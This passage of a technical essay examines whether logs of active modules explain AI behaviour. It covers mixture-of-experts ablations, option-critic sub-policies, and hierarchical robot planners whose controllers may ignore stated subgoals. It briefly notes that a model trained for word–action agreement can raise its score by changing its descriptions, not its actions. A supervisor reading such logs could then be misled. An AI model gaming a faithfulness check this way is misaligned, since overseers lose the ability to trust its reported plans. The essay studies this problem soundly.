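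Some of that gap is inevitable, because the best of 33 attempts will usually beat any one of them. But the corresponding gaps in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, two of the models Engmann and colleagues audited, were 20.8 and 24.9 points. A sample of 200 ordinary positions would contain at most a few dozen such tokens, and the rest would dilute any effect.

On the difficult tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the gap also grew with depth, from 11.4 points in the first layer to 12.8 in a middle layer and 20.4 in the last. No later expert can correct a mistake made in the last layer. OLMoE's ablation results fit this pattern of larger gaps in deeper layers.

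The targeted tests also used routing data differently from Engmann and colleagues, whose four statistics pool all the text an expert processes. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn compared routing when the model was right with routing when it was wrong, and the multilingual study compared mathematics with general text. Like contrastive explanations, these comparisons set one case against another. An engineer investigating a wrong answer may therefore learn more by comparing its log with the log of a similar question that the model got right than by looking for the expert with the highest weight.

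### Self-repair

An ablation can also understate what an expert contributed, because other components may compensate for its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this effect, known as self-repair, also occurs after the removal of much smaller parts of attention layers, though the repair was imperfect and varied a lot.

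It is natural to picture a backup that switches on when the main component fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensation is there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the signal for the answer. They then gradually changed that signal, from its normal strength (λ = 1) through zero to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much later components contributed:

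contribution = own + γλ

Of the 81 components tested, 68 followed a sloping line, whereas a backup that switched on would stay flat and then jump. In 52 of those 68, γ was negative, meaning that the component always counteracted the signal.

Suppose an expert adds 3 points to the score for "true", and this causes a later component to subtract 1. Removing the expert removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2. Direct logit attribution would put the expert's contribution at 3 points, while an ablation would put it at 2. Both figures are correct, but only the ablation measures how much the score depended on the expert. Ahmad and colleagues studied models without experts, so the size of this effect in a mixture-of-experts model is unclear.

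Removing an expert from a mixture-of-experts model can also change the model's later routing. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn saw signs of this when switching off experts corrected 3.9% of GLM-4.5-Air's wrong answers, more than normal variation between runs. They suggest that the model sometimes reached the answer by a different route, and that such rerouting may have hidden the importance of some experts they removed.

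Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured the effect of later routing directly. They replaced active experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 with idle ones and recorded the change in the gap between two answers' scores. When they repeated this while forcing later layers to keep their original experts, the change still averaged 91.2% of its previous size in Qwen and 92.8% in Gemma, but the error of a standard method for predicting it fell by about 99% in both models. Later routing had little influence on the average size of the effect but accounted for nearly all of the error in predicting individual cases. An engineer who wants to know what an expert did for a particular answer has to rerun the model without it, and should log the rerun as well, because later layers may choose different experts.

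## Option-critic: learned sub-policies in reinforcement learning

An expert in a language model processes one token at a time, so few people would read its log as a series of purposeful actions. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward, a module often stays active for many steps. A reader who sees "option 3" for 40 moves and then "option 1" for 15 may assume that the options are skills such as "fetch the key", even if nobody designed them that way.

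### What an option is

An option is a sub-policy with rules for starting and stopping. It has three parts:

- an initiation set, which lists the situations in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action a in situation s while the option is running;
- a termination function β(s), which gives the probability that the option hands back control on reaching s.

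The selector, called the policy over options, picks an option. That option chooses the agent's actions until it terminates, and then the selector picks again.

The usual test environment is FourRooms, a 13 × 13 grid divided into four rooms connected by narrow doorways. The agent can move up, down, left or right and has to reach a goal. In the original work on options, researchers specified the options in advance, using the doorways as subgoals. In a log from that kind of system, "option 3" might mean "go to the west doorway" because a researcher had designed it to do that.

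### What the surveys claim

*A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that hierarchical agents are inherently explainable because an observer can see how the high-level policy schedules subtasks, and that even non-experts can follow this. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot finding its way through a building. The forces at its joints are hard to interpret, but a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" is easy to follow.

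This is plausible when people define the subtasks. Saulières lists four works that attach human-readable labels or descriptions to the policies, and three in which a planner arranges symbolic actions and the agent learns a low-level policy for each. In these designs, the label exists before the behaviour, and the designer can train the sub-policy to match it. The sub-policy may still not match its label, a problem that also arises with robots that have a planner and a controller.

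In their survey, Klissarov and colleagues also note that not all hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. Qing and colleagues say in theirs that the high-level policy reveals only a general intention, not what influenced the agent at a particular step. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) proposes adding a separate explanation that gives each action's estimated probability of success for both the whole task and its subtasks.

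The evidence behind the claim is thin. According to Qing and colleagues, researchers evaluated all the hierarchical methods in their survey by describing examples of the agent's behaviour. They class this as an informal measure and recommend asking people to predict the agent's actions and counting how often they are right. The R5 robot experiment came closer to this, but it used hand-written modules and did not test people's predictions. To test the claim for learned options, researchers would need to show the active option to only half the participants and compare the two groups' predictions.

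### Learning options from reward alone

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) describes an agent that learns its own options instead of relying on a human to design them. The user specifies only the number of options, and every option can start in any state. The agent learns the options' policies, their termination functions and the policy over options together, using only the reward for the main task.

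The rule for learning when to stop compares the current option with the alternatives:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Q(s, o) is the reward the agent expects if it continues with option o from situation s, and V(s) is the reward it expects if the selector chooses again. If the difference A = Q(s, o) − V(s) is negative, training makes the option more likely to stop there. For example, if option 3 is worth 0.70 in some cell and the best option is worth 0.75, A is −0.05, and training makes option 3 more likely to stop in that cell.

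In FourRooms, agents with four or eight options learned to end them most often near the doorways, although nobody had told the agents that doorways were useful. When the researchers moved the goal, the option-critic agent recovered faster than agents without options. In Seaquest, a submarine game, an agent with two options used one mainly for going up and the other for going down, which Bacon and colleagues called easy to interpret.

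The doorway result is probably the most appealing evidence that learned options correspond to human ideas, but some of the pattern could arise just because the agent visits doorways often. Every route between rooms passes through one, which gives the agent more chances to adjust the stopping probability there.

### Two ways for options to degenerate

Option-critic has two well-known failures. In one, a single option runs almost all the time. *Attention Option-Critic* (Chunduru and Precup, 2022) reports a FourRooms agent that used one of its four options 88% of the time, another 12% of the time and the other two never. In the other, options last for only one step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that both failures reduce the method to ordinary reinforcement learning, since the agent has either one policy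 for everything or options that amount to single actions.

An agent can maximise its reward by choosing well at every step, so the reward doesn't favour keeping an option running. The stopping rule makes this worse. If V is the value of the best option, then A, the current option's value minus V, is never positive, so training can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it.

Both failures make a log uninformative. If one option always runs, every entry is the same whatever the agent does. If options last one step, the log is as long as the list of actions and no easier to follow. The second failure can also be hard to see in a log, because the selector may pick the same option again after it stops. Unless the log also records terminations, 40 consecutive entries of "option 3" could represent one decision or 40.

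### Charging for switches

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, made switching expensive. Their deliberation cost η is a small penalty each time an option ends. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ, the average cost per step is

(1 − γκ)η

With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of η = 0.02, an option that always stops after one step loses 0.02 per step, while one that continues 90% of the time loses about 0.002. The penalty replaces A with A + η in the stopping rule, so an option keeps running unless it is worse than the best alternative by more than η.

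Without a penalty for switching options, the probability of ending the current option soon rose to 100%. With the penalty, an agent playing Amidar kept each option for long stretches and switched at some of the intersections, where it had to choose a direction. Setting the penalty η to 0.02 raised the score from 512 to 880 on Amidar and from 2,625 to 20,100 on Hero. The results were sensitive to the details of the penalty, and an agent trained with another version, which also counted future switching penalties, scored zero on Hero at the lowest setting.

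Harb and colleagues argue that longer options are easier to interpret, and that an agent could communicate its intent by sending only the option's identifier. Longer options make the log shorter, but the identifier communicates intent only to someone who already knows what the option does. The penalty also encourages the agent to stay with an option whether or not that option has a purpose anyone could describe.

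### Limiting what each option can see

Chunduru and Precup gave each option a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the agent's observation before it reaches the option. In FourRooms the observation marks only the agent's current cell, so the mask shows how much of that signal reaches the option in each cell. Training penalised masks that resembled each other and masks that changed abruptly between neighbouring cells.

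In their example, the four masked options ran 19.5%, 34.3%, 8.1% and 38.1% of the time, each mostly in its own part of the grid. They kept to these areas, even after the researchers moved the goal or blocked a doorway. Ordinary option-critic options kept changing even after the agent had learned the task, so a description of option 3 written at one stage of training could be wrong at a later one.

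A mask restricts what an option can respond to, which makes it better evidence than a description written afterwards. The restriction is loose, since the probability that an option ran where its mask was below 0.01 was 0.17. The method also worked less well with eight options. In one example, two options accounted for 70% of the steps, and the researchers left out some runs that had not finished learning. They wrote that one option in Seaquest "appears to focus on" the fish and divers in the middle of the screen, but did not report changing the fish or divers to test this.

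*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related remedy, the Interest Option-Critic, which learns where each option may start so that no single option can be used for the whole task.

### Forcing a switch at every step

These remedies assume that it matters when options stop. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) tested this on the original option-critic. Earlier work had found that agents with more options learned to reach the goal faster, which suggested that committing to a course of action was useful. Liu and Jing trained matching agents whose options had to stop after every step, so the selector chose again each time.

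The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000. Each figure is an average over 350 training runs in each of five versions of the grid, which differed in how often random events moved the agent.

| Options | Learned stopping rule | Forced to stop every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 |

With eight options, the agent needed about an eighth as many steps as with one, whether or not it could commit to an option. The differences between the columns were within the margin of error.

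In this experiment the agent lost one point for each move. With the original reward, which the agent receives only at the goal, the learned rule did affect the number of steps during training, but the effect varied with the number of options. The rule reduced steps by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased them by 11% to 37% with eight.

Liu and Jing also give a mathematical explanation. Suppose the stopping rule and the selector use the same estimates, and the rule stops an option unless it is worth more than the best one available. No option can be worth more than the best one, so the rule stops every option at every step, which makes it identical to the forced version.

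If the selector tries uncertain options but the stopping rule uses only current estimates, the rule can block useful exploration. In one example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability ¾, and a bad one always gives ½. The agent tries the good option twice at the start and, with probability 1/16, gets nothing both times, so its estimate for that option is 0. Whenever the selector picks the good option again, the stopping rule compares 0 with ½ and keeps the bad option running. The agent never corrects its mistake and loses an average of ¼ per step. An agent forced to stop every step would eventually try the good option again. In other examples, the same rule keeps the agent from wasting time on a bad option, so the result doesn't show that the learned rule is always worse.

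### Options that fail in different places

If commitment doesn't explain the improvement, something else about having more options must. FourRooms is small enough to compute which moves shorten the route to the goal from every cell. Liu and Jing counted an option as failed in a cell if its most likely move there did not shorten the route. They call this "policy necrosis", because the option has usually stopped learning in that cell.

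They then sorted the cells into three classes. In the first, every option has failed, so the selector can't make a good choice. In the second, at least one option is usable but the selector's top choice has failed. In the third, the selector's top choice is usable. The table shows the results for one version of the grid, in which the agent sometimes jumped to a random cell.

| Options | Every option failed | Usable option missed | Usable option chosen | Expected steps |
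|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 220.5 |

The individual options did not improve. On average, a single option failed in 59.0% of cells when it was the only one and 59.4% when there were eight. But cells where every option failed became much rarer.

The numbers are even more striking when compared with random guessing. Two of the four moves shorten the route in 65 of the 103 cells, and one does in the other 38. If each option picked its favourite move at random in every cell, the share of cells in which all K options failed would be

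(65/103) × (½)^K + (38/103) × (¾)^K

For one, two, four and eight options, this gives 59.2%, 36.5%, 15.6% and 3.9%, almost exactly what Liu and Jing measured. The options' most probable moves were therefore about as good as random guesses in this version of the task.

The calculation also explains why all eight options fail together in more than 1.5% of cells, the share expected if failures were independent and equally likely in every cell. Some cells have only one good move, and this is enough to produce the higher figure. Liu and Jing, who noticed the overlap, infer instead that options trained together tend to fail together.

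The selector's top choice was usable in 53% of cells, compared with about 41% for a random pick among the eight options. That gain seems small beside the fall from 960 steps to 220. The random picks that the selector still made 10% of the time during testing probably explain the difference. An agent in a cell with at least one usable option would eventually draw one, but an agent in a cell where every option had failed could escape only if a random event moved it.

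### Exploration as a repair

The options fail because their choice of move becomes nearly fixed too quickly. Option-critic's original settings multiply the estimated advantage of an action by 250 before using it to adjust the option's preferences. If all four moves start out equally likely, an advantage of 0.008 raises the probability of the sampled move to about 71%, and an advantage of 0.032 raises it to about 99.9%. The option then almost never tries the other moves, so it can't learn that one of them is better. The advantage estimates are mostly wrong early in training, so the choice of move is nearly arbitrary.

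Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes with the original reward and then made two copies of each. One copy continued as before, while the other took a random action 10% of the time inside its options. They switched off these random actions before testing, so any improvement had to come from what the agent had learned.

With one option, the expected number of steps was 306.7 without the random actions and 55.4 with them, and all 350 runs improved. With eight options, it was 56.4 without them and 60.4 with them, so exploration no longer helped. One option with exploration did about as well as eight without it. When the agent lost a point for each move, agents that explored throughout training got worse as options were added, from 36.5 steps with one option to 85.0 with eight. The eight options had to share the same amount of experience that one option had to itself, and the selector had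 more ways to choose badly.

These results come mostly from a grid with 104 free cells, and the test for failed options requires knowing the right moves in advance. With the original reward and a slightly different test, a typical option failed in about half of the cells, so the match with random guessing may not hold in other settings. Liu and Jing also trained neural networks in two continuous versions of FourRooms, where exploration again cut the steps needed with one option, from over 960 to 300 or fewer. The comparison of stopping rules was too noisy to be conclusive. With eight options, the learned rule was 29% better in one environment and 16% worse in the other, and both differences were within the margin of error.

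The failure may also be milder in game-playing agents. Bacon and colleagues noticed that options in their Atari agents quickly settled on single actions, and added a penalty to discourage this. A deliberation cost changes the objective the stopping rule is trained on, so Liu and Jing's proof doesn't directly cover that case.

### Why hierarchy helps

Earlier work on more complex tasks also found that hierarchical agents can succeed for reasons unrelated to meaningful subtasks. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), Nachum, Tang and colleagues studied a simulated four-legged robot that had to get through a maze or push blocks. Hierarchical agents did well on four such tasks, while ordinary agents made almost no progress.

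One experiment separated learning from exploration by training an ordinary agent alongside a hierarchical one, with 30% of the ordinary agent's training data taken from the hierarchical agent's experience. With rewards added up over a few steps at a time, the ordinary agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. It could evidently learn the tasks without a hierarchy once it had useful experience to learn from.

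They then trained five ordinary agents on the main task and picked one at random to act for several steps at a time, with no high-level policy. This method performed as well as the hierarchical agents on three of the four tasks. A log of the training would show "agent 3" active for a stretch and then "agent 5", just as a log of options would, even though each agent was chosen at random.

Nachum and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy came from better exploration. They studied only a few designs, all with fixed intervals between high-level choices, and did not test whether skills learned for one task help with another. Klissarov and colleagues still count such transfer among the main benefits of hierarchy. A skill that an agent reuses across many tasks may be more likely to deserve a name.

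### "Option 3 active near the doorway"

Suppose an agent in FourRooms has eight options and has learned without added exploration. Its log shows option 3 active in a cell beside the west doorway. A reader might infer that option 3 is a skill for leaving the room, that the selector started it because the doorway was near, and that it will take the agent through it.

Liu and Jing's results give little support to any of this. In the version of the grid shown in the second table, a typical option favours a helpful move in only about 41% of cells. The doorway normally has only one move that leads towards the goal, so an option that favoured an arbitrary move there would be wrong three times out of four. Even if option 3 heads for this doorway, it may favour an unrelated move two cells away.

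The selector's choice is also weak evidence. The selector may have picked option 3 at random or because it had the highest estimated value. In 43% of cells, the option with the highest estimate is a failed one even though a usable one exists. Option 3 also may not have carried the agent through. It may stop after a single step, and forcing it to stop then would make little difference to how quickly the agent reaches the goal.

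The log correctly identifies the sub-policy, or option, that chose the move. Which option acts can matter more than which expert acts in a language model, because those experts are often redundant. If each option favoured one of the four directions at random, two options would disagree three times out of four, so a different option would probably have moved the agent in a different direction. The choice of option helps determine the action, but that doesn't mean the option has a purpose.

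An engineer can find out what option 3 does by placing the agent in each cell and reading off the option's most probable move. Doing this for all eight options in all 103 cells takes 824 lookups.

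## Robots that announce a subgoal: does the controller follow it?

The options that option-critic learns are identified only by number, but many current robots express their subgoals in words or coordinates. In a hierarchical vision-language-action model, a planner, usually a large model that processes images and text, produces a subgoal such as "pick up the plate". A second network, the controller, turns the subgoal into motor commands. A log of the subgoals is easy to read, but it records only the planner's output. The controller may have done something else, or it may have done what the subgoal described without being influenced by it.

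### Two routes to the controller

*τ0-VLA* (2026) describes a planner that selects the appropriate subtask and a controller that determines how to execute it. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) includes two well-known examples, Hi Robot and π0.5. Hi Robot breaks a complex instruction into steps for a separate controller, while π0.5 uses one model to predict a subtask in words and then generate movements. Other planners produce waypoints, which are positions for the robot to reach in turn.

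Another survey, *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), calls these intermediate outputs "explicitly interpretable to humans". In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff, Tavella and colleagues (2026) also say that such outputs make a robot more transparent. But they point out that developers usually train the language and the actions separately, and that success rates don't show whether the language matches the actions.

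The controller can't work from the subgoal alone, because "pick up the plate" doesn't specify where the plate is. It also receives camera images, as *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes, and many controllers receive the original instruction as well. If the instruction is "clear the table" and only a plate is left, the controller can determine the next movement without the subgoal. If most training examples are like this, training does little to make the controller use the subgoal.

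### Erasing the waypoint

Xie, Ma and colleagues (*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, 2026) tested whether the controller follows the subgoal. They adapted π0.5 so that its planner produces up to seven waypoints at a time, each with a target position q for the arm, a command to open or close the gripper, and a duration d in control steps. The controller takes one waypoint at a time, along with the images, the instruction and the robot's current position s. It generates movements by gradually refining random noise ε, so the same inputs can produce slightly different movements.

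Their first measure, sensitivity, compares the effect of changing the waypoint with the effect of drawing new noise:

S(δ) = median ‖π(q + δ; ε) − π(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π(q; ε′) − π(q; ε)‖

Here π is the controller's output, δ is the change to the waypoint and ε′ is the new noise. Everything else stays fixed. Their second measure, utility, is the success rate with the original plan minus the success rate with the target positions erased:

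U = SR(P) − SR(P̃)

To erase a target, they replaced it with the arm's current position. This left the gripper commands and durations in place.

On 64 segments of movement, new noise typically changed the controller's actions by 0.118 in the model's units. Erasing the target changed them 0.6% as much. The controller responded more to its other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the actions 281% as much as new noise did, swapping the instruction 158% as much, and adding four steps to the planned duration 19% as much. The duration may have mattered more than the target because it is hard to infer from an image.

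The researchers then ran 500 simulated episodes of LIBERO-Long, a set of ten tasks with many steps. The robot succeeded in 91.0% of them both with the original plan and with every target erased, so U was zero. A log of its waypoints would have recorded the planner's output accurately but explained almost nothing about where the arm went.

The result shows that a robot can perform well and produce sensible-looking plans while its controller makes almost no use of the planned positions. It doesn't show that the original π0.5 ignores its subtasks, because Xie and colleagues built this system for the experiment.

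### Making the controller use the target

Their first attempted fix sent the target to every layer of the controller, as a displacement from the arm's current position, which made the controller depend too much on the target. Suppose a demonstration moves the arm 10 centimetres to the right in ten steps. The displacement is the sum of the ten movements, so in training the controller can get close to the right answer by moving one centimetre per step, without using the images. It then can't properly correct the arm's course when the arm drifts.

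The second version restricted the new route in three ways. It used the displacement only in the early, coarse stages of generating a movement. During training, the researchers also added noise to the target, so the controller had to check it against the images, and withheld it 15% of the time.

| Controller | Change in actions when target erased (S) | Response to images, relative to original | Success with plan intact | Points lost when target erased (U) |
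|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 |
| Unrestricted route | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 |
| Restricted route | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 |

The unrestricted version shows why sensitivity is not enough on its own. Its movements depended heavily on the plan, and it failed at 85% of the tasks. (It also used a slower planner than the other two, but the slower planner had worked about as well with the original controller.)

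With the restricted route, the target clearly affected the movements and the robot succeeded more often. It still completed 88.8% of the episodes with every target erased, a drop of 7.4 points. That drop may overstate how much the controller needed the plan, because erasing a target meant setting it to the arm's current position. This amounts to a command to stay still, so the controller received a misleading plan rather than no plan.

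Xie and colleagues trained each version only once. On a real two-armed robot, the restricted version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials and the original controller with the same planner succeeded in 46, a difference too small to show much.

### Tasks that make the plan redundant

The choice of tasks affects these results. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) examined the four LIBERO task sets and found that in LIBERO-Long the scene largely determines what the robot should do. In LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share one scene, so only language specifies which one the robot should perform.

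DeepThinkVLA is a single model that writes a short piece of reasoning, including the next step, before each burst of ten actions. It isn't strictly a two-level system, but researchers can replace its text just as they can replace a planner's subgoal. On LIBERO-Goal, the model normally succeeded in 97.3% of episodes. When researchers changed the object named in the instruction, for example from the stove to a cream cheese box, the model reasoned about the wrong object, and its success rate on the original task fell to 11.5%.

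They then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the reasoning the model would have written for the right one. Success rose to 59.3%, and all ten tasks improved. The images were compatible with every task, so only the inserted text identified the correct goal, and the controller was evidently using it.

Changing the objects named in the reasoning, with the instruction left correct, lowered success by about 20 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 4.7 points on LIBERO-Long. The same controller can therefore depend on its plan in one setting and hardly at all in another. This is another case of redundancy, here between inputs rather than modules. It also means Xie and colleagues measured utility on tasks where a plan was unlikely to matter much, although the 0.6% figure still shows that their original controller hardly reacted to a target that contradicted the scene.

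Karnik, Lee and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about DeepThinkVLA in *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026). In 100 episodes with the correct instruction, the model succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 89% with corrected reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. None of these differences was statistically significant. Replacing the text changed the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the bursts, but not in a direction that matched the new text.

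They also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the text. When the model's output included an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and hardly moved the rest of the time. The 9.0% may partly reflect timing, because a robot about to grasp a bowl may spend the next ten steps reaching for it. The opposite movements are harder to explain this way. After an output that included an intention to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

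### Why matching words and motion are not enough

A natural way to check a plan is to compare it with what the robot did. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, explain why this can't settle the matter. They studied driving models that write a scene description z₁, a justification z₂ and a manoeuvre z₃, such as "keep lane", before producing a path a. They call a model mechanistically faithful if its images o affect the path only through this chain of text. For the last step, this means:

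P(a | do(z₃ = z′), o) = P(a | z₃ = z′)

Suppose the camera shows a straight road, the model writes "keep lane", and a researcher overwrites this with "turn right". A faithful model must produce a path that turns right. If the car still goes straight, the images are reaching the controller by a route that bypasses the written subgoal.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a usable controller. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends, so the controller needs the images to make the turn. It is more reasonable to require that the text determine which manoeuvre the car makes, while the images help determine how the car carries it out.

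Testing every model this way is laborious, so Foutter and colleagues also define a check that needs no intervention. The check tests whether five pairs agree, including the scene and its description, the justification and the manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre and the path. They prove that a mechanistically faithful model always passes, given a perfect judge of agreement. But an unfaithful model can pass too. For example, one part of a car's network might write "stop" at red lights while another part brakes at red lights. The words and the motion would always agree, but overwriting "stop" with "go" would not change the braking.

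The proof also assumes that words have the same meaning for the controller as for a reader. A controller that always turned left when the text said "turn right" would depend entirely on the text and still fail the check.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a case of good agreement without faithfulness. They ran driving models in a simulator and compared each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed with what it did. ORION's words matched its motion between 74% and 100% of the time, depending on the situation. Its text also affected its driving, but not through the text's meaning. Inserting text that had accompanied braking into a run on an empty road shortened the car's predicted path over three seconds by an average of 0.437 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it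 by 0.846 metres.

Alpamayo 1.5's driving matched its text less well, with agreement as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because it had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for braking. But the text did affect its driving in the way a reader would expect. When the researchers inserted text about a car ahead on an empty road, the model had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal after 5.9 seconds. Judging the two models by agreement alone would therefore have led a reader to trust the wrong one.

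The second route can also protect a robot from a bad plan. Nguyen and colleagues told Alpamayo 1.5 that the road was clear when it was not. The model always stopped for a car blocking the lane, but it hit a simulated pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials. They caution that the simulator's images were unlike the model's training data, which probably made it rely more on the text than it normally would.

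### The human evaluation and the attempted repair

Foutter and colleagues also asked whether better driving accompanies better reasoning. On 200 driving scenes, they compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, from before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed substantially and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's.

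Steering improved most reliably where the later version had the better explanation. But paths also improved where both explanations were equally poor, and in some cases where the earlier version's was better. The researchers call the link between explanations and driving inconclusive, which seems right, because splitting 200 scenes into so many categories leaves few in each, and nobody changed an explanation to see whether the driving changed. A controller could also get better at carrying out the same plan, which would improve the driving without changing the explanation.

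They then trained a model with a reward for passing the five checks. On German roads it had not encountered in training, its words and path passed all five in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Its paths were slightly less accurate. In 66 scenes with an artificial hazard, such as a falling cyclist, it responded properly in both words and path 7.6% of the time (about five scenes), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5.

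Another weakness of training for agreement is that a model can improve its score by changing the words instead of the movements. In the method Wulff and colleagues propose, for example, a scoring model ranks pairs of subtasks and movements, but only the planner learns from the ranking. The planner could therefore become better at describing what the controller was going to do anyway.

### Sound plans that the controller fails to carry out

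*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied robots whose plans were usually right. In one example, the task was to put soup and butter in a basket. The model correctly wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but then grasped the cream cheese. On tasks like those in its training data, the plans were 100% accurate, and most failures came from the movements.

Their fix leaves the model unchanged. After the model writes a plan, it generates ten possible sequences of movements. A simulator predicts how each would end, and a separate vision-language model compares the predicted final image with the plan. The robot carries out the first sequence whose predicted result matches the plan. This raised success to between 94% and 97% on familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the background and the camera's viewpoint, success was only 45%, still well above the other methods they tried.

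The repair can work only if at least one of the ten sequences achieves the subgoal. It also relies on good predictions, which were easy to get here because the robot was simulated. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings.

This method also makes a log of subgoals more informative, because the plan helps determine which movements the robot carries out. If the log shows "pick up the soup", a separate model has at least judged that the chosen movements would achieve that. A system that only passes the plan to the controller has no such check.

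### An ignored plan and a failed attempt

The controller may have reached for the cream cheese because it ignored the plan and chose an object based on the scene, or because it used the plan but mistook one package for another. Overwriting the plan can help distinguish these faults. Suppose three robots are working at the same table, and an engineer changes the subgoal from "pick up the soup" to "pick up the butter".

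| Controller | Subgoal "pick up the soup" | Subgoal "pick up the butter" |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan | lifts the soup | lifts the butter |
| Ignores the plan | lifts the soup | lifts the soup |
| Attempts the plan badly | reaches for the soup and drops it | reaches for the butter and drops it |

With the original subgoal, all three logs are the same. If the engineer adds the outcome to the log, it reveals the clumsy robot's failure but shows no fault in the robot that ignores its plan. The engineer can predict that robot's behaviour well from its log as long as the scene and the plan point to the same object. If they come to point to different objects, perhaps because someone has put a second can on the table, the log will become misleading without warning.

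The subgoal is a good partial explanation of what the clumsy robot did. It explains why the arm went towards the soup rather than the butter, but not why the soup fell. An engineer who reads this log can reasonably work on the controller rather than the planner.

One rerun may not be enough to distinguish the faults, since random noise alone can change a movement. Xie and colleagues' sensitivity measure accounts for this by using the effect of new noise as a baseline. The engineer should also choose a scene in which either object would be sensible to pick up, as in LIBERO-Goal. Otherwise, a controller that uses its plan only when the images are ambiguous would appear never to use it.

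The difference matters most to someone who supervises the robot by reading its subgoals. If the supervisor changes the subgoal in the log from "pick up the knife" to "pick up the spoon", a clumsy controller will reach for the spoon and perhaps drop it, but a controller that doesn't follow its subgoals will still pick up the knife, even though the log shows "pick up the spoon".

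## Systems designed so that naming the active part is informative

Xie and colleagues had to retrain their robot's controller before its logged targets helped explain its movements. Other researchers have tried to design systems whose logs are informative from the start. The most direct approach is to build the modules from rules that a person can read.

### Experts with readable rules

Suppose a car's braking system has two experts. Expert 1 brakes if the gap to the vehicle ahead is under 5 metres, and expert 2 brakes if the gap is under 10 metres. The selector picks expert 2 when the road is wet. On a wet road, the car brakes and the log shows "expert 2, gap 8 metres".

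An engineer can answer all four questions about this entry without rerunning anything. The name "expert 2" refers to a known rule, and the car followed it. Expert 1 would not have braked at 8 metres, so the choice of expert mattered. The selector picked expert 2 because the road was wet, and expert 2 braked because 8 metres is less than its 10-metre threshold.

If a neural network replaces the selector's rule, the engineer can no longer tell why the selector picked expert 2. The engineer also can no longer tell from expert 2's rule what the car would do at a different gap. The rule implies braking at 9 metres, but the gap may also influence the selector, and if the selector picks expert 1 at 9 metres, the car won't brake.

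Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, built both kinds of system for tables of data and time series. Each expert is either a linear regression, which multiplies every input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, or a small decision tree. The selector gives each expert a probability w_i, and the most probable expert makes the prediction alone. Training mainly minimises this quantity (leaving out a constant):

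−log Σ w_i exp(−‖Y − f_i(X)‖² / 2)

Here f_i(X) is expert i's prediction and Y is the correct answer. The sum is large when the selector favours an expert whose own prediction is accurate, so each expert can specialise in some cases. Extra terms encourage the selector to use every expert and the experts to differ. The researchers then freeze the experts and train the selector on its own.

The table shows the error in predicting sales at Rossmann stores from 30 features, so lower numbers are better. Each mixture has 20 experts.

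| Model | Selector | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One linear regression | none | 1,499 |
| One small tree | none | 1,181 |
| Mixture of linear regressions | linear | 1,299 |
| Mixture of linear regressions | neural network | 671 |
| Mixture of small trees | linear | 821 |
| Mixture of small trees | neural network | 548 |
| One neural network | none | 458 |

Making the selector readable almost doubled the error with linear experts and raised it by half with trees. In the more accurate mixtures, an unreadable selector evidently does much of the predicting.

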